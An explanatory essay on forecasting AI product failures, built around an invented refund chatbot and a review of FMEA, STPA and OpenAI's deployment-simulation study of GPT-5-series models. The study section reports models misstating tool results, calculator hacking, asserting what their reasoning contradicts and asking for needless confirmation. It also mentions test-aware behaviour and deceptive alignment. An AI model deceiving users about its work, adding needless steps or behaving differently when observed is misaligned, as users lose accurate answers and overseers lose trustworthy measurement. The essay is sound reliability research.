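# Why It Is Hard to Predict What Failures an AI Product Will Have

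## What it means to forecast a fault in an AI product

Before a company releases an AI product, its staff usually try to predict what will go wrong with it. They list possible problems, test the product, pay outsiders to attack it, and sometimes let a small group of users try it first. Engineers have made such forecasts for aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work. Forecasts for AI products are still weak because nobody knows how to list every way a learned system can go wrong, tests differ from real use, and a rare problem may never appear in testing.

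People in different fields use the basic terms in conflicting ways, so an invented example helps to keep the terms distinct. Suppose an online shoe shop's website has a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to reply in ordinary language. The chatbot answers questions about orders, looks up the returns policy, and can send refunds of up to €200 without an employee's approval. It handles 100,000 conversations a month.

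### Faults, failures and incidents

A failure is an occasion on which a product does not do what its makers or users are entitled to expect. If the chatbot refunds a pair of shoes that the customer bought two years ago, that is a failure. A fault is the cause inside the system: perhaps a coding error in the part that works out the age of an order, or a badly learned rule by which the chatbot gives way to anyone who complains three times. These senses stay close to those of Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 attempt to settle the terms for computing as a whole. They add that a fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. A product may therefore contain many faults and show few failures, and although people speak of forecasting an AI product's faults, what they mostly want to know about is its failures. (Some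 engineers also use "fault" differently. In *Failures and Failure Analysis*, a chapter of Norwegian lecture notes, it means the state of an item that cannot perform as required.)

Users may be entitled to expect more than the makers wrote down. Suppose the shop instructs the chatbot to refund any pair that arrives damaged, and a customer gets two refunds for the same pair by reporting it in two separate conversations. The chatbot followed its instructions, but this is still a failure, because the instructions did not properly describe what the shop wanted. Avižienis and colleagues observe that people may recognise this sort of failure only from its consequences. Here, the shop's accountant finds the extra refund at the end of the month.

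A failure mode is a kind of failure, described generally enough that it can happen more than once. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the "manner in which failure occurs" and gives the example of a valve that does not open. The definition does not include the cause, so "refunds an order outside the returns window" is one failure mode whether a date error or a badly learned rule causes it. Modes and causes are easy to confuse. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), an early list, includes eleven kinds of attack and six kinds of failure that need no attacker. One of the six is "incomplete testing", which is a reason a failure reaches users rather than a way of failing.

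"Hazard" is the most troublesome of these terms because engineers and policymakers use it differently. Thomas (2013), in teaching slides for safety engineers, defines it as a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. By this definition, the chatbot's hazard is that it can send money without an employee checking. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses the ocean to show how hazard differs from risk. The ocean is the same hazard to everyone, but a great risk only to someone crossing it in a rowing boat. The shop's €200 limit is a safeguard that reduces the risk, as a bigger ship would. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, written for policymakers, defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, which includes what an engineer would call a near miss.

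An incident is a failure or misuse that caused harm, or nearly did, and that somebody recorded. The OECD uses the word only for actual harm, which includes harm to property and breaches of legal obligations. For example, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot had given a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. Many failures never become incidents, since a customer who gets a wrong answer and doesn't report it leaves no record.

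### Three forecasting tasks

Kaplan and Garrick describe risk as a set of triplets (s, p, x), where s is a scenario in which something goes wrong, p is its probability, and x is the damage it does. A forecaster therefore has three separate tasks: to name the kinds of failure, estimate how often each will occur, and judge how much harm each does.

Kaplan and Garrick call it misleading to rank failures by likelihood multiplied by size of loss, because this equates a likely small loss with an unlikely large one. A thousand wrong refunds of €50 add up to the same loss as a single theft of €50,000, but the shop can absorb the refunds as a cost of business and might not survive the theft.

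The tasks also succeed and fail separately. Suppose the shop makes a forecast and then compares it with the first 100,000 conversations:

| Failure mode | Forecast number | Forecast harm, each time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds an order outside the returns window | 40 | €60 lost | 45 times, €60 lost each time |
| Describes a returns policy the shop does not have | 5 | An annoyed customer | 90 times, annoyed customers |
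| Gives one customer's address to another person | 1 | An apology | Once, to a man the customer had fled |
| Refunds the same order twice | Not on the list | None given | 12 times, €60 lost each time |

The shop predicted the kind, number and harm of late refunds well. It also named the invented policies and judged their harm fairly, but it expected 5 cases and got 90. With the leaked address, it got the kind and number right but badly misjudged the harm. Nobody thought of double refunds, so nobody estimated their number or harm, since both estimates depend on first naming the failure.

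A forecast can identify the right failure but get its rate wrong. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tracked a failure they call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They knew about it from an earlier model. For GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 but measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Such errors predate AI. *STPA Handbook*, a manual of hazard analysis by Leveson and Thomas (2018), describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

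Harm has no single scale, which makes it hard to forecast for a different reason. The OECD lists physical, psychological and economic harm, only some of which is easy to quantify. It also considers how widely the harm spreads and whether anyone can reverse it. The shop can, at least in principle, recover a mistaken refund, but it can't make an address private again once it has been disclosed.

### How a learned system differs from a designed one

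In a conventional refund system, a programmer writes a rule, such as "refuse if delivery was more than 30 days ago", and anyone who doubts the rule can read it in the code. If the programmer made a mistake, it is somewhere in that code.

A language model's behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, and nobody writes it in this way. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The shop can still give the chatbot written instructions, including the 30-day rule. But the chatbot's way of responding to instructions is also learned, so the shop can be unable to tell when it will break the rule. Asking the chatbot for its reasons is of limited help. As Pan and colleagues point out, the expert systems of earlier decades worked from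 explicit rules that people could inspect, whereas a current model produces a chain of reasoning that involves chance and may not reflect how it reached its answer, even when the answer is right.

The chatbot also accepts far more inputs than the shop's old refund form. If the form had five menus with ten choices each, it allowed 100,000 combinations, and a computer could try them all. The chatbot accepts any text, and twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can make 10^80 sequences (a 1 followed by 80 zeros). Nearly all of these are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Avižienis and colleagues already considered exhaustive testing impractical for most computer systems, so this is a difference of degree, though a very large one. Customers will also use the chatbot for purposes the shop never had in mind, from homework to fraud. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues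 (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the classic techniques for finding hazards were developed for bounded, deterministic systems, and that the complexity and generality of current AI can strain them.

The cause of a failure can also be hard to find. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which its language model presents as current. A technician accepts it and takes the wrong action, although no single component seems to have failed. The shoe shop's chatbot could fail in the same way by presenting last year's returns policy as current. Such failures occurred well before language models. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs sent false signals as they unfolded. Engineers knew that the sensors behaved like this, but the software's requirements left it out, and the software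 shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Investigators could trace that failure to a missing requirement, but a learned model often has no written requirement or line of code that explains the failure and can be corrected. The makers can retrain the model or reword its instructions, but either change may alter behaviour elsewhere. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence about the old configuration may then no longer hold, so a forecast for the chatbot can go out of date each time the shop changes it.

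### Scoring a forecast

A forecast is hard to improve if nobody checks it. Williams and colleagues settle on a measuring procedure before release, run the same procedure on real conversations afterwards, and score the forecast in three ways.

Coverage is the share of later failure modes that the forecast named. The shoe shop named three out of four, or 75%. Vague wording can easily inflate this score. If the shop had written "sends money it should not send" instead of "refunds an order outside the returns window", the double refunds would have counted as foreseen and coverage would have been 100%, but the shop would have been no better prepared. Coverage also counts only failure modes that somebody has noticed.

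The next score applies when a new version replaces an old one, and measures whether the forecast got the direction of change right. A basic question in many release decisions is whether the new chatbot will fail in a given way more or less often than the current one. The score is unreliable when the change is small. If the old chatbot made 42 late refunds per 100,000 conversations, the shop's forecast of 40 was a slight decrease, but the actual 45 was a slight increase. The shop got the direction wrong even though its forecast was nearly right. Williams and colleagues therefore give particular attention to failure modes whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

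The most demanding score measures how close the predicted rate came to the actual rate. Williams and colleagues divide the larger of the two rates by the smaller, which treats guessing too high and guessing too low alike. The shop was off by a factor of about 1.1 on late refunds and 18 on invented policies. A rate of zero would make the ratio infinite, so they estimate the rate from K cases in N conversations as (K + ½)/(N + 1). If the shop had run 10,000 trial conversations and seen no double refund, it would enter about 5 per 100,000 instead of zero. Calculating a rate requires a count of conversations as well as a count of failures, but Pan and colleagues complain that records of AI failures rarely include how much people used the system.

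None of the three scores measures harm. The shop could do well on all of them and still underestimate the harm from a leaked address, believing it would only have to apologize.

### Three views and where they part

People who work on these forecasts tend to take one of three views. Some want analysts to list failures in advance, because a methodical search of the design (failure mode and effects analysis is a classic form) can find dangers while they are still easy to remove. Others prefer to sample realistic use, so that nobody has to think of every failure beforehand. Deployment simulation, for example, replays past conversations with the unreleased model. A third group expects to learn most after release, by watching real use closely and pooling reports in incident databases, because some failures appear only once people depend on the product.

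Writers on risk and safety disagree about how complete a list of possible failures can be. Critics of a well-known study of nuclear reactor safety worried less about the scenarios on its list than about those nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this objection. They proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability from the evidence. Leveson and Thomas are more hopeful, and hold that their own method can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development.

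They also disagree about whether tests match real use. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its AI customer-service agents in simulation. The tests caught problems such as failed tool calls, but any tool that changes something in the world returned only a simulated response, so its real effects went untested. A shoe shop that tested its chatbot this way would move no money and could easily miss the double refunds, which depend on what the payment system recorded from an earlier conversation.

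The remaining dispute is over how well anyone can estimate rare failures. Williams and colleagues, who argue for sampling, concede that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

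## The case for listing failures in advance

Safety engineers start from the premise that a hazard has to be identified before anyone can design it out. If the shoe shop realises during planning that its chatbot might refund the same pair of shoes twice, a programmer can make the payment system refuse the second refund, perhaps in an afternoon. If the shop realises only after launch, it has to recover the money from customers and change a system that other software may already depend on.

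Late analysis also tends to be less candid. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), argues that a company with a nearly finished design is under heavy pressure not to find a major safety problem in it. Leveson's example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. According to the accident report, the safety work had focused on showing that the aircraft was safe, when it should have focused on finding features that might be unsafe.

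The engineers also claim that people identify more failures by searching systematically than by relying on intuition. Someone wondering what might go wrong with a chatbot will probably think of rude replies and made-up facts, because those are familiar. With a method, the same person goes through every function of the product and asks the same questions about each.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

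Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s, first on military equipment and later on spacecraft and nuclear plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out the usual procedure. Analysts write down every function of a product, or every step of a process, and list the ways each can go wrong. For each failure mode they record three things and score each from 1 to 10: the effect, for its severity; the cause, for how often it is likely to occur; and the control that might reveal the failure, for how hard detection is. A detection score of 1 means that the control will almost certainly catch the failure, and 10 means that it almost certainly will not. The product of the scores is the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000:

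RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

Three rows of an FMEA for the refund chatbot might look like this, with the scores in brackets:

| Function | Failure mode | Effect (severity) | Cause (occurrence) | Control (detection) | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the age of an order | Refunds an order outside the returns window | The shop loses about €60 (3) | The chatbot gives way to repeated complaints (6) | An accountant compares refunds with order dates every month (4) | 72 |
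| Explain the returns policy | Describes a policy the shop does not have | A misled, annoyed customer (4) | The instructions omit unusual cases and the chatbot fills the gap (5) | Staff read a conversation only if the customer complains (8) | 160 |
| Answer questions about deliveries | Gives one customer's address to another person | A customer may be in danger (9) | The chatbot accepts a name and order number as proof of identity (2) | Software flags replies that contain an address (4) | 72 |

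The shop would deal with the invented policies first. If employees read a random sample of conversations every week, the detection score might fall from 8 to 4 and the RPN from 160 to 80, though the chatbot would still invent policies just as often. The late refunds have a better remedy, because a programmer can move the date check from the chatbot into ordinary code. That might cut the occurrence score from 6 to 1 and the RPN from 72 to 12.

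The scores are less reliable than the list of failures. The address leak and the late refund both score 72, though one could get somebody killed and the other costs €60. Kaplan and Garrick raised this objection to multiplying likelihood by loss, and a sensible team would act on any severity of 9 or 10 whatever the RPN. The scores also depend on opinion. The shop originally thought that a leaked address would only require an apology. A severity of 2 would have given the leak an RPN of 16, the lowest of the three.

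For AI products, such scores are often based on little data. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, describes its severity ratings as its authors' illustrative judgements, not validated risk scores. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of attempts to have language models do the scoring, reports that the models can suggest failure modes quickly but estimate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, so people have to check the results.

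The more useful part of FMEA is its prompts for thinking of failures. In their 2023 analyses, Rismani and colleagues asked whether the product might fail to perform each function, perform it only in part, overdo it, or do something unintended. If the function is "send a refund", the customer might receive no money, too little, too much, or the same refund twice, or the money might go to the wrong person. Someone using these prompts could think of the double refund, which the shop left off its list, in about a minute.

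Chemical engineers developed a similar set of prompts for the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) explains that a team combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature. "More" and "flow" give "increased flow", and the team then works out what could cause that and what would follow. For software, longer phrases replace the guide words, such as "Function executes when trigger conditions are not satisfied", which for the chatbot would mean issuing a refund that no customer requested.

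### Leveson's argument against the older tools

Leveson thinks these tools rest on an outdated idea of why accidents happen. Engineers devised them 50 to 70 years ago for machines that usually failed because something broke, so the tools focus on how components might fail. Software does not wear out, and it usually causes a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended in circumstances where that is unsafe. Human error has changed too. Operators now supervise automatic systems, and they often make mistakes because they misunderstand what the system is doing.

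An explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014 shows what Leveson has in mind. Operators were warming up a reactor after maintenance when ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, reacted with the catalyst pellets inside and produced gas. A protection system closed to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. The safety devices had all worked as designed, so an analyst who went through them one at a time, thinking about how each might break, could easily have missed the danger. The designers had also believed that a runaway reaction was impossible because earlier tests had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. The catalyst's composition had changed since then, and nobody had repeated the tests.

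Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a matter of control. It has four steps, which the shoe shop could follow like this:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The shop wants to avoid losing money, customers' privacy and its reputation. One hazard is that the chatbot can send money the shop does not owe.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. Managers give the chatbot instructions and receive a monthly report. The chatbot sends refund commands to the payment system, which replies only "done" or "failed".
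3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts consider what happens if the controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too long or too short a time. One unsafe action is a refund command for a pair that the shop has already refunded.
4. **Work out how each could come about.** A controller acts on its picture of the situation, and that picture may be wrong. The chatbot starts every conversation knowing nothing about earlier ones, and the payment system never mentions past refunds.

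The last step identifies the missing information as well as the failure. The shop can show the chatbot a record of past refunds or, more safely, have the payment system reject the second command. FMEA also found the double refund, but an analyst looking for a broken part would not have found one. Leveson calls HAZOP, one of the older methods, very powerful, but cites a comparison at a fertiliser plant in which STPA found causes that HAZOP had missed.

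### Trying the methods on AI

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning systems as part of their jobs. Many said FMEA and STPA would bring order to work they did piecemeal, but they doubted their employers would give them the time, since a risk assessment can delay a launch. Several could not see how either method would work on a product with no defined use, such as a general-purpose language model.

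The 2023 study also carried out the analyses, on a product that generates pictures from written descriptions. The researchers interviewed 8 developers and evaluators, held workshops with 15 artists, and then applied both methods to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters, and using the product to plan a video. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours. In total, the researchers identified more than 50 possible failures and hazards, even though they had no detailed information about the model.

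Some of these failures were familiar, such as sexual images of people without their consent. Others appeared to be new. For example, a filter meant to remove non-English text from the training data might also remove new English words, or words used only by certain social groups, and the product would then serve those groups badly. STPA added organisational failures, such as a safety team sending its filtering requirements too late for the engineers to use.

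This is decent evidence that a methodical search can produce specific, plausible entries without details of the model, if the analysts first talk to people who build and use such products. It is weaker evidence that the search works better than intuition, because the study had no comparison group that only brainstormed. The researchers also acknowledge that this kind of analysis is hard to validate, since it predicts failures that have not yet happened.

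Engineers have since adapted the methods for AI. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin dispenser and an image generator for storyboards. It finds that the steps carry over but need adjusting. For example, a component can change roles. A sepsis alarm that is supposed to advise doctors becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to act on it. The paper also adds a type of scenario that traditional STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what the system can do without a matching change to its safeguards. The change of catalyst at Moerdijk is a fair precedent, but a company may update an AI model far more often than a plant changes its catalyst.

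Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI and call their version AI-FMEA. They sort failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. Their summary table lists twelve failure modes, each with typical causes, warning signs and controls. For "unsafe actions", the causes include ambiguous procedures and excessive permissions, the warning signs include an attempt to make a destructive change, and the controls include human confirmation and a way to undo the action. A shop could use the table as a checklist, but it would have to work out what an unsafe action by its own chatbot would be.

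Other researchers use language models to produce the suggestions. *RiskLens* (2026) describes three such tools. AHA! generates examples of how a product's failures might harm particular groups of people. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and classifies their risk under the EU's AI Act. Farsight retrieves reports of past incidents related to what a developer is building. *Farsight* (2024) explains that the tool also draws a tree that branches from the developer's prompt to possible uses, then to the people each use affects, and then to the harms they might suffer. The developer can edit every branch, because the tool's designers want people to think about harms themselves rather than just read a list.

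These tools take little effort to run and they widen the search, but their evaluations do not show that they predict failures. In *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024), 25 AI practitioners across nine user studies rated the tool's risk classifications for facial recognition as 94.5% accurate. That figure measures whether the output looks right to people in the field, and a tool could score just as well while omitting the failure that matters most. Long lists also take time to check, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes the automatic removal of wrong and duplicate suggestions as a challenge for future work.

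### Why a learned model is hard to list

FMEA starts with a list of parts or functions. A bicycle has brakes, a chain and tyres, and mechanics know how each fails. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and none of them corresponds to a function such as checking an order's date. One research scientist told Rismani and colleagues in 2022 that in larger models "the boundaries are not there anymore".

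*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes the same difficulty in cars. ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics and software, assumes that engineers build a system from distinct units. Some experimental cars instead used a single learned network that turned camera images directly into steering commands. Even if engineers could find parts of such a network that did separate jobs, retraining it on slightly different data might rearrange them. An FMEA of those parts could therefore be out of date after the next training run.

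Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, concludes that FMEA is the wrong tool for AI. FMEA comes from hardware engineering, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often, whereas software fails because of flaws in its design. A learned model is harder still, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf is right about the model, but rejecting FMEA as a whole seems too strong. The three rows for the chatbot list what the product has to do, not its internal parts, and the prompts work well enough at that level. The problem also predates learned systems. Teikari wrote in 2014 that the failure modes of software components were "generally unknown".

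Salay and colleagues also looked for failure modes that only learned components have. They found distinctive faults, such as a poor training set or a badly chosen network structure, but all these faults lead to one type of failure, "an incorrect output for some input". Most software failures fit the same description, so the researchers saw no reason to change the standard's method of failure analysis.

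This description is less reassuring to a forecaster because it doesn't specify which inputs cause the failure. With conventional software, someone can often find those inputs by reading the code. If a programmer types 31 instead of 30 in the refund rule, the code shows that the shop will wrongly refund orders delivered exactly 31 days ago. The chatbot may grant late refunds to customers who mention a funeral, or who write in Portuguese, or who do both after a long argument, and the shop can't work out which from the chatbot's design.

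The shop could try to list the conditions instead, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose ten factors might affect the chatbot's behaviour, including the customer's language, the reason for the return, the method of payment and the length of the conversation, and each has ten possible values. That makes ten billion (10^10) combinations. At 100,000 conversations a month, the shop would need more than 8,000 years to see each one once.

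Testers can partly solve this problem. If a failure requires only two conditions, such as Portuguese and payment by gift card, about 120 well-chosen conversations are enough to cover every such pair. But some failures require four or five conditions at once. The testers must also have picked the right ten factors, and the chatbot may respond to something nobody thought of, such as a customer who types in capital letters.

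The contents of a published list of AI failure modes depend heavily on who writes it. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a framework for classifying unsafe behaviour by AI agents, has 14 failure modes, including one as broad as "Flawed Planning or Reasoning". Its successor, *AgentDoG2* (2026), came out six months later with 21 failure modes and 50 subdivisions. One addition covers agents that break a rule by combining several tools, even though each step passes its own check. The longer list is probably better, but there is no obvious point at which such a list is complete.

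People can also make a list look complete by making its entries vague, as the shop could have done with "sends money it should not send". *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) includes instructions for a tool that suggests risks, which give "Creates bias in the system" as a bad entry and "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good one that an employer could readily test for.

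Likelihood ratings can be vague too. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) illustrates FMEA with the failure mode "Deceptive alignment occurs", which roughly means that a model only appears to share its makers' aims. It rates the occurrence of this failure as "Low but non-zero", which almost no observation could show to be wrong.

However, the more precisely people describe each failure, the more entries they need, and the easier it is to leave one out. For example, an employer that checks only whether applicants' names affect a model's ratings will not notice if the model marks down applicants for a gap in employment.

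### Containing a failure whatever its cause

Safety engineers have a good reply to all this, which is to analyse the whole product and its controls instead of trying to list every way the model can go wrong. What the chatbot can do to the shop's money depends on the short list of powers the shop has given it. The chatbot can lose money directly only by sending a refund command.

The shop can therefore put a small program between the chatbot and the payment system. Before any money moves, the program checks that the order exists and is recent enough, that the shop has not already refunded that pair, that the amount does not exceed the price, and that the money will go back to the card used to pay. The chatbot cannot change or bypass these rules. The cause of a bad refund command then matters little, because the program stops the command whether it comes from a date error, a learned habit of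 giving in or a fraudster.

A spending limit helps even with causes that the rules do not catch. At €200 a refund, 100,000 conversations could in theory cost the shop €20 million a month. With a limit of €2,000 a day, it could lose at most €62,000 in a 31-day month, and the shop can calculate that maximum without predicting any failure modes.

Several writers who doubt that anyone can list a model's failures favour this approach. Khlaaf recommends assessing risk at the system level. Salay and colleagues suggest a "safety envelope", which limits the learned component to behaviours known to be safe. Pan and colleagues advise companies to describe an agent's work as carefully as they would a junior operator's, but to restrict its authority as if it were "an untrusted service account". *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi,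 2022) recommends that hospitals apply FMEA to the whole clinical process around a learned model, because bad outcomes often come from the workflow rather than a technical failure.

The approach works best when the product can cause harm only through a few actions that ordinary code can check. A refund is ideal because code can check its amount, date and recipient. The insulin dispenser that Rismani, Dobbe and Moon studied is a harder case. A maximum dose would protect a patient from an overdose, but too little insulin can also harm the patient. To set a safe minimum, the engineers would have to know how much insulin the patient needs at that moment, which is what the learned system is there to work out.

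It works badly when the harm comes from the words. An invented returns policy reaches the customer through the same channel as a true one, and a simple program cannot tell them apart. The shop could have a second model check the replies, but that model is also a learned system, so it will let some inventions through and block some correct answers. It may also make the same mistakes as the first model. Salay and colleagues recommend using different models with different training data so that a disagreement exposes an error, and Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. The shop's safest option, though it leaves little need for a chatbot, is to answer every question about returns with a fixed text that an employee has written.

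The reply also works only if somebody knows what the product is for. Rismani and colleagues found that "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary for their picture generator, because nobody could say which hazards within it were controllable. They narrowed it to making and sharing a particular storyboard, where the artist's prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish all offered some control. The shoe shop can easily set a narrow boundary like this, but the company that trained the underlying model cannot, because its customers may use the model for almost anything. In Khlaaf's view, the risks of general models are intractable to evaluate because the models have no defined operating envelope, and a company should assess each intended use separately.

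Containment does not forecast failure rates either. STPA deliberately leaves out probability because Leveson judges risk by how well the controls enforce the safety rules, not by how likely each failure is. That makes sense for double refunds, which the shop can block outright. It helps less with invented policies, because blocking them would mean giving up much of what the chatbot is for. Before launch, the shop would like to know whether to expect 5 invented policies a month or 90, and STPA does not provide an estimate.

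## The case for sampling realistic use before release

The most direct way to get that number is to give the chatbot real customer questions and count the invented policies. This doesn't require anyone to guess beforehand which questions will cause trouble. Suppose the shoe shop has kept conversations from an older chatbot. The shop picks 10,000 of them at random, has the new chatbot reply, and finds nine invented policies, or 90 per 100,000 conversations.

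Supporters of this approach argue that customers produce situations analysts never think of. A tester might not imagine someone asking for a late refund in Portuguese and mentioning a funeral, but if one customer in a thousand does so, a sample of 10,000 conversations will include about ten. The shop still has to recognise the failures in its sample. Williams and colleagues therefore say that sampling turns coverage into two more manageable problems: simulating enough conversations and examining them carefully enough. Computers can do most of this work. As OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out, a company can then improve its coverage by paying for more computing, whereas writing more tests by hand takes more of people's time.

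Sampling also estimates how often failures will happen in ordinary use, which hand-picked tests do not. One of OpenAI's regular pre-release tests, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed replies 21% of the time in the harassment part of this test, but about 0.06% of the time in ordinary ChatGPT use. The test shows how the model handles difficult cases, but as a forecast it would be too high by a factor of more than 300. A model is also less likely to recognise replayed conversations as a test and behave differently.

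### The five steps

Deployment simulation, OpenAI's version of the method, works like this:

1. **Sample past conversations.** The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep everything that came before each message and discard everything after it.
2. **Generate new replies.** The unreleased model answers each message, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
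3. **Look for new failure modes.** An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. **Estimate the rates.** The researchers add any discoveries to their list of known failure modes and fix the instructions by which a grading model will recognise each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the rate forecast.
5. **Check the forecast.** If the company releases the model, the same graders examine its real conversations, and the researchers compare the two sets of rates.

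Each simulation covers a single reply. In real use, a customer might argue with a bad answer, and the new model's earlier replies would have shaped the conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. This result is reassuring for failures that happen within one reply. Simulating more turns would not help the shoe shop with double refunds, because the customer asks for the second refund in a separate conversation.

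### A trial on four releases

The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and more than half were with GPT-5.4. All came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and the researchers removed identifying details. They left out business accounts, coding agents, and any conversation with an attached file, so the results apply to ordinary chat.

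The researchers tracked 20 failure modes. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hateful or sexual material, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to be working on a task in the background. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. For the dishonest behaviours, it also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. Afterward, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main forecasts were therefore blind, which matters most for a fair test, but they came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

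The simulation was compared with Challenging Prompts, which covers nine of the failure modes, and with a naive forecast that every rate would stay the same as it was for the previous model.

### What the forecasts got right

In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts, the older test, predicted 7 (54%). Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism, where it could not predict a change either way because no model had failed any of its prompts. It seems fair to count these misses, since a test that no model fails is not much use for forecasting. Without those three cases, the simulation's lead narrows to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

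Across 60 forecasts (20 failure modes for each of three releases), the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This correlation is less informative than it looks because some failure modes are a hundred times as common as others and remain so from one model to the next. Even a forecast that reuses the previous model's rates will therefore correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

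Some individual forecasts were very good, as these rates per 100,000 replies from Williams and colleagues show:

| Failure mode | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presents as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
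| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's value most clearly. False claims about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. A company with that forecast before release could have retrained the model or warned its users.

### Why "no change" was hard to beat

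Overall, however, the simulation did not beat the naive forecast. The researchers had committed themselves to a scoring rule that measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct. For a forecast rate p and K failures in N replies, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

and a lower score is better. On this measure the simulation did better for 11 of the 20 failure modes, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, so the test gives no support to the claim that simulation is more accurate).

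The rule gives much more weight to common failures. The penalty for predicting 100 cases when 500 occur is about a hundred times the penalty for predicting 1 when 5 occur, although both forecasts are wrong by a factor of five. A few rows of the table therefore determined the result. The simulation's largest gain came from the false claims about tools, and its largest loss, almost exactly the same size, came from the fabricated facts in the fourth row. Its next largest loss came from calculator hacking.

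The result also depended on a typing error. In the registered version, the researchers had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the naive forecast look worse than it was and the simulation seem slightly better by comparison (p = 0.20). They also found an error in the rates they had derived from Challenging Prompts, and correcting it improved that forecast too. The simulation still came closer for six of the nine failure modes (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmed because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

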